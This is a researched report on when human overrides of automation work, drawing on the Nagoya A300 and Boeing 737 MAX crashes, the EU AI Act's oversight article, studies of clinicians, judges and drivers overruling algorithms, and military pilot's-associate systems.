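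The captain could see which mode was on. He named it aloud twice after the autopilots engaged, which is hard to reconcile with Gawron's statement that the pilots believed they had completely disengaged the go-around. But he apparently did not know how to leave the mode or what it was doing to the stabiliser. The investigators estimated that the crew pressed only the land-mode button, which could not cancel a go-around. To cancel it, the crew needed to select a different mode for both direction and height.

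Pushing the column made matters worse. A push of more than 15 kilograms normally disconnected the autopilot, but not in land or go-around mode. The push moved the elevators, which are hinged surfaces behind the stabiliser, and the autopilot countered by moving the stabiliser the other way. The stabiliser has about three times the elevators' area, so the autopilot's input was bound to prevail. For some seconds the two inputs cancelled out, and the nearly level flight hid the conflict.

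Disconnecting the autopilots then failed to meet the last condition, because it left the captain with a badly trimmed aircraft and no knowledge of the cause. With the column fully forward, he asked, "What's the matter with this?" The trim switches were working again by then, but he used them only intermittently.

The manufacturer had allowed pilots to overpower the autopilot to protect against faulty behaviour, and the operating manual warned that doing so could put the aircraft out of trim. The FAA notes that the designers assumed crews would not push against an engaged autopilot for long, but crews had already done so in 1985 and again at Helsinki in 1989. In June 1993 Airbus offered a software change that let a 15-kilogram push disconnect the autopilot in go-around mode above 400 feet. Airbus only recommended the change, and China Airlines put it off until the aircraft needed other maintenance.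 The altitude limit that Rudisill describes matches this modification, which the accident aircraft lacked. Its autopilots were on only above 400 feet, so with the new software a hard enough push would have disconnected them.

The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission listed twelve causes, including the delayed modification, poor coordination between the pilots, and the captain's late decision to take over. Better training might have helped with the last two. The investigators still asked the French authorities to review the design with Airbus, because training can do only so much for people who must think under extreme stress about functions they rarely use. France made the modification mandatory four months after the crash. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) wanted a broader change that would let pilots disconnect the autopilot by force at any altitude and in any mode.

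### The 737 MAX: an override that kept expiring

On the Boeing 737 MAX, the pilots' commands took effect, but software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) then reversed them. Boeing added MCAS because the MAX's larger engines tended to raise the nose when the aircraft was already at a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). MCAS moved the stabiliser to bring the nose down.

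The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes how MCAS worked. It was active only in manual flight with the flaps retracted, and it moved the stabiliser when a sensor showed an angle of attack above a threshold. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement at any time with the trim switches on their control wheels, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS moved the stabiliser again five seconds later.

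On Lion Air flight 610, in October 2018, the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. MCAS trimmed the nose down for 10 seconds, and the crew trimmed it back up. After almost two minutes with the flaps extended, MCAS trimmed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew fully countered all but the last few movements, which they countered only in part. All 189 people on board died.

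The trim switches were within reach and worked every time. But each use gave the crew only a few seconds, so if they needed longer to diagnose the fault, they had to do it between interruptions. The lasting remedy was a different override, a pair of cut-out switches that shut off electrical power to the trim motor.

A different crew had found that remedy on the same aircraft's previous flight. The captain used the cut-out switches, turned the power back on, saw the problem return almost at once, and cut the power again. The crew then trimmed by hand until they landed. The Anchorage Daily News reported in *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification* (2019) that a third pilot was travelling in the cockpit and seems to have been crucial in working out what to do. Boeing had not told airlines or pilots that MCAS existed.

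The crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, in March 2019, also appear to have used the cut-out switches, after only two MCAS movements. But the aircraft was still trimmed nose-down, so they had to keep pulling on the column to stay level. The switches had disabled both MCAS and the pilots' own electric trim. About 32 seconds before impact, the recorder logged two brief electric trim commands from the pilots, so the power was probably back on. Five seconds later MCAS trimmed the nose down again. All 157 people on board died. The switches had stopped the fault but left the aircraft in a dangerous state, and the pilots could not restore the electric trim that could correct it without also restoring MCAS.

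Certification had assumed a much easier task for pilots. Boeing rated an unintended activation of MCAS as "major", which is less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". According to the NTSB, that rating assumed that pilots would readily recognise the problem, act immediately to relieve the force on the controls, and follow the procedure for a runaway stabiliser. FAA guidance supported this, stating that such forces "are not considered to exist for any significant duration". The analysis therefore allowed almost no time for diagnosis.

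Boeing tested pilots in a simulator, but it simulated only the stabiliser's movement, not the sensor failure that caused it. On the real flights, that failure also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and produced alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The crews therefore faced several problems, some of which suggested a different emergency, instead of the single problem with a visible symptom that pilots had faced in the simulator. On all three flights, the crews responded differently from how Boeing had assumed they would.

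Pilots had a written procedure that would have disabled MCAS, and one crew followed it and landed safely. But Boeing expected pilots to recognise a *continuous* nose-down movement as a runaway stabiliser, and MCAS paused whenever they trimmed against it. The Jakarta Post's *Boeing jet design flaw led to Lion Air JT610 crash* (2019) quotes Indonesian investigators, who concluded that Boeing's assumptions were consistent with industry guidelines but "turned out to be incorrect". The guidelines were therefore also at fault. The NTSB found that FAA guidance let manufacturers make such assumptions without clear direction on how several simultaneous alerts would affect pilots, and it made seven recommendations to the agency.

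### What written requirements cover

The most prominent legal text on override is now Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024. It requires providers to design high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, so that people can oversee them effectively. The article covers some of the seven conditions more fully than others, and it does not apply directly to aircraft and cars, which come under separate EU rules.

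| Condition | What Article 14 requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the machine is acting | The overseer can monitor its operation | Whether the system must signal each action |
| Can tell it is wrong | The overseer can understand its limits, detect anomalies, interpret its output and stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it | How well real overseers must perform |
| Has time | Nothing specific, beyond "effective" oversight | Whether the system may act faster than a person can respond |
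| Can reach the control | A "stop" button or similar procedure | Where it is and how quickly it works |
| The command takes effect | The overseer can disregard, override or reverse the output, or interrupt the system | What to do about outputs that nobody can reverse |
| The machine does not resume | Nothing specific | Whether it may restart by itself |
| The state left behind is safe | The system comes to a halt "in a safe state" | What to do when no halt is safe |

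The article asks for these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", so regulators could interpret it as requiring time limits and restart rules. But as written, an override that failed as the MAX's did could satisfy much of it. The final row would be a problem for any machine that cannot simply halt, such as an aircraft.

The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. In 2026, EU legislators agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as lifts.

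*Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo, 2025) presents fourteen rules of thumb drawn from a review of 120 articles. One of them, "Defer to People", holds that users must be able to take full control because they are responsible for the outcome. Under this rule, a manual override is not enough, because a machine can also determine the outcome by swaying the user's judgement, so designers should help users break away from wrong advice. Under a companion rule, people need both the ability and the time to monitor and intervene, and a person overloaded with other tasks has neither.

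Two more of the rules concern diagnosis. Displays should show the current mode, its goals and what will make it change, which would have helped at Nagoya. They should also help users see when the machine's model of the world is wrong, even if the machine cannot detect the error itself. On the MAX, that would have meant showing pilots that MCAS was acting on one bad sensor. Jalaeian and colleagues refined the rules with two groups of practitioners, of eight and thirteen people, who used them to assess existing designs. Their assessments tested whether designers could apply the rules, but not whether the resulting machines are easier to overrule.

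Actual specifications contain few requirements for override. In *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements*, Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues (2026) collected 361 requirements from 14 standards, reports and papers. Only 11 of them, about 3%, concerned override or shutdown. In a second collection of 448 requirements from 19 other sources, only 4 did, just under 1%. That collection also had only three requirements about starting or restarting a system and one about recovering from failure. The researchers call this "a genuine specification gap".

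The number of override requirements is only a rough guide, because a system may need just one if it is well written. But the neighbouring categories also contain few requirements, and they cover the conditions that were not met in the accidents. One requirement in the first collection, from an international robot standard, addresses the MAX problem almost exactly. It allows a robot to resume autonomous operation after a detected failure only when somebody deliberately restarts it from outside the shared workspace.

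### An experiment with drivers

None of these documents shows how people's performance differs between kinds of override. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) compares two kinds in a driving simulator. Meaningful human control is the idea that an automated system should respond to the reasons of the people concerned, and that its behaviour should be traceable to someone responsible.

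The 24 participants, aged 23 to 36, drove along a two-lane road at a fixed 50 km/h, overtaking slower traffic. They could steer but not brake. Each drove once without automation and eight times with it. At some point on every automated drive, the car steered towards a motorcyclist without warning and would hit the rider unless the driver intervened.

Half the automated drives used haptic shared control, in which the driver and the automation both turn the wheel and each senses the other's force. The driver overrides the automation by overpowering it. The other half used traded control, in which the automation disengaged completely when the driver applied more than 0.2 newton metres of torque to the wheel, which takes only a light touch. The automation began to re-engage once the driver's torque had stayed below that threshold for a second.

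Overpowering gave better results than traded control. Under traded control, drivers reacted 1.33 standard deviations more slowly, used a peak steering force 0.57 standard deviations higher, and came closer to a collision, with a minimum time to collision 0.35 standard deviations shorter. The difference in reaction time needs some caution because the researchers defined a reaction as the first opposing force under shared control, but as the moment the driver gained authority under traded control. The inconsistent definition does not affect the measures of steering force and time to collision.

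Overpowering the automation worked in the simulated car but was disastrous at Nagoya because the two machines resisted differently. The car followed a fixed path and pushed back through the same steering wheel the drivers were holding, so they could feel the whole conflict, and it ended when they prevailed. The A300's autopilot pushed back through a second, larger control surface, and its effect built up out of sight. Overpowering is a sound form of override when the machine's resistance is limited and perceptible and does not accumulate.

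George and colleagues also asked drivers after each automated drive how much control they felt they had. They expected quicker reactions to go with a stronger feeling of control, but slower reactions did (a slope of 0.24, *p* = 0.01). They suggest that a late reaction needs a larger correction, which may feel more like being in charge. The data supported one of the fifteen predicted links between behaviour and perception, which was that drivers felt the car understood them less when they and the automation steered against each other.

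The sample was small and came mostly from one university. The drivers were also probably more alert than people on an ordinary commute, because they knew the automation might fail and it did so on every automated drive. Even so, the drivers who felt most in control tended to be those who reacted late, which suggests that asking users whether they feel in control is an unreliable way to judge an override.

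## Whether human overrides improve outcomes

An override can work as intended and still make outcomes worse if the people using it are wrong more often than the machine or if their mistakes do more harm. To measure whether overrides help, researchers have to compare their outcomes with what would have happened if people had let the machine act. They have come closest to doing this in hospitals, child-protection offices and courts, where people routinely overrule software and records are kept.

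### Drug alerts and risk scores

When a doctor orders a drug on a hospital computer, the system may warn of an allergy, a dangerous combination or a wrong dose. The doctor can usually dismiss the warning and prescribe anyway. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of such dismissals. Across the studies, clinicians overrode 46.2% to 96.2% of alerts, and expert reviewers judged 29.4% to 100% of the overrides appropriate. The share judged appropriate was at least 63.4% for allergy alerts, but ranged from 0% to 95% for warnings about drug combinations.

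The highest override rate came from an academic medical centre where reviewers judged 84.5% of the overrides appropriate. Out of every 1,000 alerts there, clinicians overrode about 813 false alarms and 149 real warnings. A system without overrides would have blocked the legitimate prescriptions that triggered those false alarms.

"Appropriate" here means that reviewers agreed with the decision after checking it against guidelines and the patient's chart. Only five of the 23 studies looked at actual harm, and Poly and colleagues report more adverse drug effects after inappropriate overrides in all five. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* covers 496 overrides of drug-interaction alerts in primary care practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals. Reviewers judged 68.2% of them appropriate. More than a quarter of the inappropriate ones exposed patients to a risk of sharp falls in blood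 pressure. The sample came from the 62 providers who overrode most often, so the results may differ for other providers.

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, created a rare test of whether people notice when a machine is wrong. The county's child-welfare hotline uses a tool that scores each case from 1 to 20 for the risk of later harm. Staff need a supervisor's approval to decline to investigate the riskiest cases, which the tool labels "mandatory". For a time, the fault made the tool read some inputs incorrectly and display wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores that staff saw with the scores the tool should have shown.

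Staff investigated 66% of all cases with a mandatory label, but only 57% of those where the label was a mistake. They were better at spotting scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. Later home visits supported these choices. The agency opened a case for more than half of the investigated families whose scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the other investigated families in that range.

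The staff had advantages that many supervisors of automation lack. They had heard the call themselves, could look up the correct records, and had learned the job before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired after the tool was introduced would do as well.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) found that bail judges made outcomes worse, on average, when they overrode an algorithm. The study covered 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. The algorithm recommended releasing or detaining each defendant, and the judges overrode it in 18% of cases. The study estimated how many defendants would have missed court or been rearrested if the algorithm had released the same share of defendants as each judge did. Compared with that estimate, the judges' overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and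 rearrests by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% would have done better by choosing at random.

The remaining 10% of judges beat the algorithm. They were about as experienced as their colleagues, but much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. They also seem to have made better use of facts that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug problems and finances, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also reacted more to irrelevant events. After hearing a case in which someone on release was arrested for a serious violent crime, they detained more low-risk defendants, with no detectable fall in misconduct. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, treats the finding about the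 better judges as only suggestive, because 62 judges is a small sample.

A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, seems to contradict this result. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) analysed interim data on 1,891 cases, randomly assigned by whether the judge saw an algorithm's recommendation. Seeing it did not make the judges' decisions significantly more accurate. But following the algorithm in every case would have imposed cash bail on more people who would not have been rearrested even without it. The judges' decisions were clearly preferable to the algorithm's if one needless cash bail counted as at least 1.78 times as bad as one release that ended in a new arrest. At lower ratios, the comparison was inconclusive.

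Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed, so they tested only how well judges ranked defendants by risk. Ben-Michael and colleagues evaluated the recommendations as issued, including the algorithm's harsher threshold for cash bail. A judge who predicts offending less accurately than an algorithm can therefore still improve outcomes by correcting a threshold that the designers set too strictly.

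The Allegheny staff tended to intervene where the machine was weakest, but people do not always do this. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites work by Sele and Chugunova in which human monitors were less likely to intervene on the least accurate recommendations.

### Taking over from an automated car

Hotline staff and judges have at least a few minutes to decide, but a driver watching a car steer itself may have only seconds. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies of how long drivers need to resume control. Drivers were quicker in urgent situations and when the car alerted them with a sound or vibration rather than only a visual signal or no signal. They were slower if they had been holding a device or doing a visual task unrelated to driving. Age had no consistent effect.

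Drivers were also quicker if they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment. On the road they might go months without one, so experiments that repeat the event probably overstate how quickly people would respond. The effect of urgency suggests that experiments could also understate it, since some drivers may have responded slowly because they saw no reason to hurry.

The average takeover time and the spread between drivers rose together, so the average alone is a poor measure of safety. Suppose a car gives its driver 7 seconds to take over, and takeover times follow a bell curve. If attentive drivers average 3 seconds with a standard deviation of 1, almost none will be late. If distracted drivers average 5 seconds with a standard deviation of 2, about 16% will be late, even though their average is 2 seconds under the limit.

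Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, note that the meta-analysis of 129 studies used average times, so individual drivers could have been much slower, and collisions happen among these outliers. They add that it measured only time, and a driver who grabs the wheel within two seconds may still swerve into the next lane. A faster response can even be a worse one, since drivers with more time available generally respond more slowly but perform better.

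### Loss of skill

Relying on automation for months may also weaken the skills that an override depends on. The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists* describes a study at four Polish centres that introduced AI assistance for colonoscopy at the end of 2021. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before the change, they found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 procedures. In the months after it, they found adenomas in 22.4% of the 648 procedures they performed without AI.

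HMP Global Learning Network's *AI Exposure May Reduce Polyp Detection Skills* reports a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for the fall, and says the association remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. But the study was observational, as Zhou's review *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025) notes. Another change at the centres, such as in the doctors' workload, could explain part of the fall.

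If the effect is real, it appeared within about three months in people with long experience. In that case, an override may work best while the automation is new, because its users still have the skills they acquired without it. A trial during that period could overstate how much protection the override will give a few years later.

### Combinations of people and AI

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, so the results bear directly on final human authority. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone (measured by Hedges' *g*), but 0.23 worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever did better.

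When people were better than the AI at a task, the two together did better than either alone (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI was better, human involvement made the results worse than the AI's own (*g* = −0.54). In one set of experiments that used the same design for several tasks, people scored 81% at classifying pictures of birds, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. At detecting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust themselves over the machine.

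Those experiments mostly predate generative AI. In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published an update, in *AutoAnalysis*, that covers only generative systems and uses AI agents to find and read the studies. They again found that combinations of people and AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53, from 420 papers) but worse than the better of the two working alone (*g* = −0.35). The second figure is based on only 171 results, because few experiments also tested the AI alone. Its confidence interval overlaps with the one from the earlier analysis, so it does not show that combinations have got worse. Combinations did better when people and AI divided the work.

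Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, show how little human correction can improve a capable model's accuracy. They gave questions on general knowledge, long documents and deception to GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, and to more than 420 people recruited online. The model answered 68.9% correctly, and the people's majority answer was correct 49.9% of the time. The model was wrong and the people right on only 8.9% of the questions, so perfect overrides would have raised the score to about 78%. In practice, a rule that chose between the two answers based on each party's confidence raised it to 69.3%.

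Xu and colleagues also showed people the model's two most likely answers on questions where it was unsure. Human accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's 37.7%. Most of the gain came from people adopting correct suggestions. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points where the model was right, but by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points where it was wrong. The participants were not specialists, so experts might catch more errors.

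Human judgement helped more in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), which tested a similar rule on a single factuality task. The AI was right 87.7% of the time overall, against 80.6% for the majority vote of human raters. But on the cases where the AI was least confident, the people scored 71.3% and the AI 60.5%. Sending only those cases to people gave better results than using the AI alone. The rule worked because the AI's confidence was a fairly good guide to its accuracy, unlike in the experiments by Xu and colleagues.

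The most favourable recent evidence comes from a study in which people could question the AI. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, analysed data from 667 people who answered mathematics, physics and moral reasoning questions, first alone and then in conversation with one of two older models. With the stronger model, GPT-4o, people did better than either they or the model did alone. They changed from a wrong answer to a right one on 29% of questions and from right to wrong on 8.6%. They improved even on questions the AI could not solve alone.

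Riedl and Weidmann then applied the same analysis to 1,621 people who had received fixed AI advice and could not reply to it. On every question where the advice was wrong, people with the AI did worse than people without it. Most of the overrides in this section resemble this situation, since a doctor cannot query a drug alert to find out what it is based on.

People and machines can also judge separately, before either sees the other's answer. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reports higher accuracy from pooling independent judgements than from giving people AI advice. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes the same advantage in a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses. Doctors and AI systems made different errors, which tended to cancel out. In an override, by contrast, the person normally reacts to something the machine has already proposed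 or done.

### The selection problem

All of these comparisons depend on what would have happened otherwise, which usually can't be observed. If a judge detains somebody whom the algorithm would have released, nobody learns whether that person would have offended. When Angelova and colleagues filled these gaps with the most and least favourable assumptions, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm ranged from 0% to 98%. They reached their figure of 90% only because the court assigned judges almost at random. Different judges therefore saw similar defendants, so the researchers could use the behaviour of people released by lenient judges to estimate how similar defendants detained by stricter judges would have behaved.

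A second difficulty is that people override machines in unusual cases. In the same court, high-risk defendants whom judges released against the algorithm's advice were 14.8 percentage points more likely to miss court or be rearrested than low-risk defendants whom judges released in line with it. The two groups differed from the start, so this gap is weak evidence of how good the overrides were. Similarly, pilots often disconnect the autopilot because something is already wrong, so comparing those flights with others would be misleading.

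Successful overrides also leave few records, so accident statistics make pilots look worse than they are. The Lion Air crew who cut power to their 737 MAX's trim motor landed safely, and their flight would probably have attracted little attention if the aircraft had not crashed on its next flight.

Experiments avoid these problems by assigning cases at random, but they provide little evidence about rare disasters. If a machine fails catastrophically once in 10,000 uses, an experiment with 1,000 trials has about a 90% chance of including no such failure. It may well record several needless overrides, and so make the override look purely harmful.

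### When mostly mistaken overrides are worth keeping

The studies of human-AI combinations mostly measure average performance, in which a misidentified bird counts the same as any other error. An override may exist mainly to prevent one very large loss, and it can succeed at that even if people usually misuse it.

Suppose a machine makes 10,000 decisions, and one is a disastrous mistake that would cause 500 units of harm. People override the machine 100 times. One override prevents the disaster, but the other 99 are mistakes, such as needless go-arounds, that cause 1 unit of harm each.

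| | Machine alone | With human override |
|---|---|---|
| Correct outcomes | 9,999 (99.99%) | 9,901 (99.01%) |
| Small losses | 0 | 99 |
| Large losses | 500 | 0 |
| Total loss | 500 | 99 |

The override makes the system less accurate and cuts its losses by about four fifths, although 99% of the overrides are wrong. In general, if a share *q* of overrides is correct, the right to override pays for itself when

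*q* × loss prevented by a correct override > (1 − *q*) × cost of a mistaken one

When *q* is 1%, overriding improves outcomes on average only if a correct override prevents a loss more than 99 times as large as the loss a mistaken one causes. Here it prevents a loss 500 times as large.

The result of this example depends on its assumptions. People may be too slow or too out of practice to catch every disaster, and the override improves outcomes only if they catch at least about one in five. If the disaster occurs once in 100,000 decisions instead of once in 10,000, the expected saving per 10,000 decisions falls to 50 units, less than the 99 lost to the mistakes. Anyone who defends an override on these grounds therefore needs to estimate how often the machine fails badly, and the evidence for that figure is the weakest.

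The harm done by a mistaken override matters just as much. If one of the 99 mistakes caused a disaster, the total loss with the override would be 598 units, more than if the machine had run alone. A mistaken go-around usually uses some fuel and takes a few minutes, but at Three Mile Island the operators shut off the pumps, which led to a partial meltdown.

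## Following the human's lead: the associate

A person can use an override to settle a disagreement with a machine. A machine that follows the human's lead should cause fewer disagreements, because it works towards goals the person has set. Military engineers took this idea furthest in their associate systems.

Zenyuh, Small and colleagues, who worked on the US Air Force's Pilot's Associate, also found all three principles among the rules that pilots proposed in interviews. Another rule let the operator turn off part or all of the associate. Their paper appeared in Taylor and Reising's *The Human-Electronic Crew* (1995), the proceedings of a workshop on teamwork between people and computers.

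Miller and Hannen (1999), in *User Acceptance of an Intelligent User Interface*, describe three characteristics of an associate. It can do roughly the same range of work as a human expert in the field. It can "take initiative when necessary, but generally follow a human colleague's lead". It also coordinates everything it does so that its behaviour makes sense as a whole.

A tool, such as a pair of binoculars, has none of these marks and does nothing until somebody uses it. An assistant runs by itself but performs a single function, regardless of what the operator is trying to achieve. Miller and Hannen class even advanced sensors and targeting systems as assistants. A coach covers the whole job, as an associate does, but steers the person towards its own standard of good performance. If a helicopter crew met an unexpected enemy, an assistant might sound an alarm, and a coach might recommend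 flying lower next time. An associate would detect that the crew's task had changed, display a map of the threat and draft the report that the crew now had to send.

The associate can follow the human's lead without waiting for orders. According to Miller and Dorneich, its designers wanted a highly competent machine with some authority to start its own activities and even to interrupt the human's. An associate that interrupts a pilot to warn of a missile is still following the pilot's lead, because the pilot wants to survive and finish the mission. This is the weak reading of the principle, in which following the human's lead means serving the human's goals. It depends heavily on how well the machine can determine those goals.

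### The two American programmes

The Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, started the Pilot's Associate project in the mid-1980s. Lockheed and McDonnell Douglas each received about $40 million to build an associate for a single-seat fighter, whose pilot has nobody to share the work with. Zenyuh and colleagues wanted to explore what such a system could do with the authority to rearrange displays, watch for pilot error, propose plans and carry out almost any procedure for the pilot. By 1991 both companies had demonstrated their systems on a full simulated mission.

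The US Army's Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate extended the work to an attack and scout helicopter with two pilots. It cost nearly $80 million and was the Army's largest research and development programme for much of its duration. It ended in 1999 with a year of flight tests in a modified Apache.

Most people who have used an associate have used a civilian one. In 2006, Miller and Dorneich called Microsoft's Office Assistant, the animated paper clip known as Clippy, the largest and most fully deployed associate to date. Its developers had little or no contact with the military programmes, but they used similar methods to infer what a user was trying to do.

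### How the helicopter associate inferred its crew's goals

Zenyuh and colleagues noticed that experienced crews of two-seat fighters spoke to each other only about once every 10 to 15 seconds. Each crew member apparently understood the other's task well enough to act without much explanation. The researchers found that modeling the pilot's intentions, workload and focus of attention was an ineffective way to give a machine the same ability, because a machine has no access to those mental states. Pilots also said they would more readily accept help based on features of the situation that they could see for themselves.

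The Army's associate therefore modelled the crew's work with a task network, a map of every task the crew could perform in the helicopter and the alternative ways of performing each one. Before takeoff, engineers adapted the network to that mission's plan. During the flight, pilots' actions and outside events switched tasks on and off, so the network tracked what the crew had done, was doing and would probably do next.

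One task in the network was "actions on contact", the response to an unexpected enemy. A sensor reading could activate it, but sensors can be wrong, and none available then could detect small-arms fire. The associate therefore also used intent estimation, which compared the pilots' behaviour with stored patterns. If the crew began evasive manoeuvres, swung their weapons round and made certain radio calls, the software inferred that they were under attack and updated the task network, even if no sensor had detected a threat.

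These inferences are often wrong when the intention is rare. Suppose the software recognises 90% of the occasions on which a crew means to attack and wrongly infers that intention on 5% of the others. If crews mean to attack on 50 of every 1,000 occasions, the software will infer an attack correctly 45 times and wrongly about 48 times. More than half of its inferences of an attack will be false, although it is right on about 95% of all occasions.

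After the software identified the active tasks, it assigned each one to a pilot, to the automation or to a mixture of the two. It could use only "legal" allocations, which people had approved beforehand. For a spot report, a short message about an enemy sighting, the pilots might approve three allocations: the copilot handles it alone, the automation handles it subject to the copilot's final approval, or the automation handles it without that approval.

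The pilots could also mark one method as strongly preferred, but the software weighed this preference against benefits such as a lighter workload. The associate might therefore send a report unchecked at a busy moment, even if the crew preferred to check its reports. The crew could prevent this only by withholding approval for sending reports unchecked altogether.

The associate then arranged the displays to suit the tasks. On contact with an enemy, it removed navigation symbols from the map and added the threat's position and range. When the crew decided to fight, the associate might replace the copilot's flight page with a weapons page. It estimated the workload each arrangement would cause, scored the arrangement, and looked for a better one until time ran out.

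Four small buttons at the upper right of the instrument panel let pilots see and correct the inferences that guided the associate's behavior. The buttons showed, in text, the current phase of the mission and the most important task for the pilot, the copilot and the associate. A pilot could press them to replace a wrongly inferred task with the right one. Miller and Dorneich paraphrase the message as "I don't intend to attack at this point", so the associate should stop trying to help with an attack. Such a correction changes the machine's goal, so the pilot doesn't have to undo each display change that follows from the wrong one. The display was new to associate systems, and it gave pilots a direct way to tell the machine what they were trying to do, which the Nagoya crew lacked.

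### The 1998 simulation

Boeing tested the associate in February and March 1998 in a simulator with realistic cockpits, projected scenery, enemy forces, and people playing the wingmen and the command post. Eight pilots took part as four crews. Over two weeks, each received about 14 hours of classroom teaching and 11 hours of practice in the simulator.

Each crew flew 14 short scenarios, seven with the associate and seven without it, and then four full missions of an hour or more, two with it and two without. The missions were similarly difficult, and the order varied between crews to limit the effect of practice. The helicopter had the same advanced sensors, communications and targeting equipment every time, so the comparison isolated the effect of the software that tied them together.

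On a standard workload questionnaire, the pilots' average score was 46 with the associate and 57 without it, a statistically significant difference. They reported less mental and physical demand, less time pressure and less effort with the associate. They also rated themselves just over half a point more effective at their mission tasks on a five-point scale. Their answers to a separate question about how well they had performed did not differ significantly, perhaps because they judged themselves against what was possible with the equipment they had.

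The pilots reported overriding or correcting the associate's display changes between "seldom" and "now and then". They said the software "frequently" recognised actions on contact when it should have, but also activated that task between "seldom" and "now and then" when they meant to fly on past the threat. They rated each of the four buttons at least 4.0 out of 5 for usefulness and described the associate as almost always predictable. Miller and Hannen suggest that this predictability and the buttons made the pilots more willing to tolerate the associate's mistakes.

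The pilots could turn off any of the display behaviours before or during a full mission, and all eight left all of them on. This is encouraging because it reflects a choice as well as an opinion. But they were in a trial of the system and may have felt they should use it.

The simulation also left out task allocation, the most contentious part of the design, because the engineers lacked the time and money to implement it. The associate never decided who should do what, and it estimated intent only for actions on contact. The pilots therefore accepted a machine that rearranged their displays and offered plans, which is much less than taking over part of their work. The published results are all subjective. Pilots estimated from memory how often they had overridden the associate, and the engineers, who worked for two of the companies developing it, had not finished analysing the performance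 data.

### Serving more than one person

With two pilots on board, the associate may have two leads to follow. Miller and Riley, in another paper in Taylor and Reising's collection, proposed that it should be subordinate to each pilot within that pilot's area of authority and settle conflicts according to the chain of command. To help one pilot, it might then have to give the other an order. They concluded that it must distinguish commands it is relaying from its own suggestions. Otherwise a copilot might obey the machine's suggestion, believing it to be the pilot's order.

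Miller and Riley expected the idea to extend to an oil refinery or paper mill, where 30 or more operators share the aims of production and safety and agree on who is in charge. A hospital was harder, because doctors, clerks, technicians and patients have different goals and no single chain of command, so no machine could follow all of them at once. Miller and Riley proposed many associates, each serving one person, group or function. The associates would negotiate with one another and refer unresolved conflicts to people.

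### Consent, exception and delegation

An associate saves work only by doing things its operator has not decided in detail. Miller and Dorneich accept that some loss of control is therefore inevitable. But designers can choose when the operator gives permission and what happens if the operator does nothing.

| Arrangement | When the person gives permission | If the person does nothing | Main weakness |
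|---|---|---|---|
| Management by consent | Before each action | The machine does not act | Approval takes time and can become a habit |
| Management by exception | Never explicitly, because silence counts as permission | The machine acts | A busy person may not object in time |
| Pilot authorisation levels | In advance, task by task | Depends on the level set for that task | The pilot must remember which level applies |
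| Delegation by "plays" | When calling a play | The machine keeps carrying out the last play | The play may not fit an unforeseen situation |

An overloaded operator may fail to approve a needed action under consent, or fail to veto a harmful one under exception. Consent is therefore better where a wrong action would be worse than none, as in firing a weapon, and exception is better where delay would be worse than a wrong action, as in releasing decoys against an incoming missile.

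The UK's Cognitive Cockpit project let pilots make this choice separately for each task, through a scheme called Pilot Authorisation and Control of Tasks. At the lowest of its six levels, the pilot does everything, and at the highest, the computer acts automatically unless the pilot interrupts. At the four levels in between, the computer gives advice on request, volunteers advice, acts if the pilot authorises it, or acts unless the pilot revokes the action. For example, a pilot could have the computer manage fuel automatically but require permission for any change of route.

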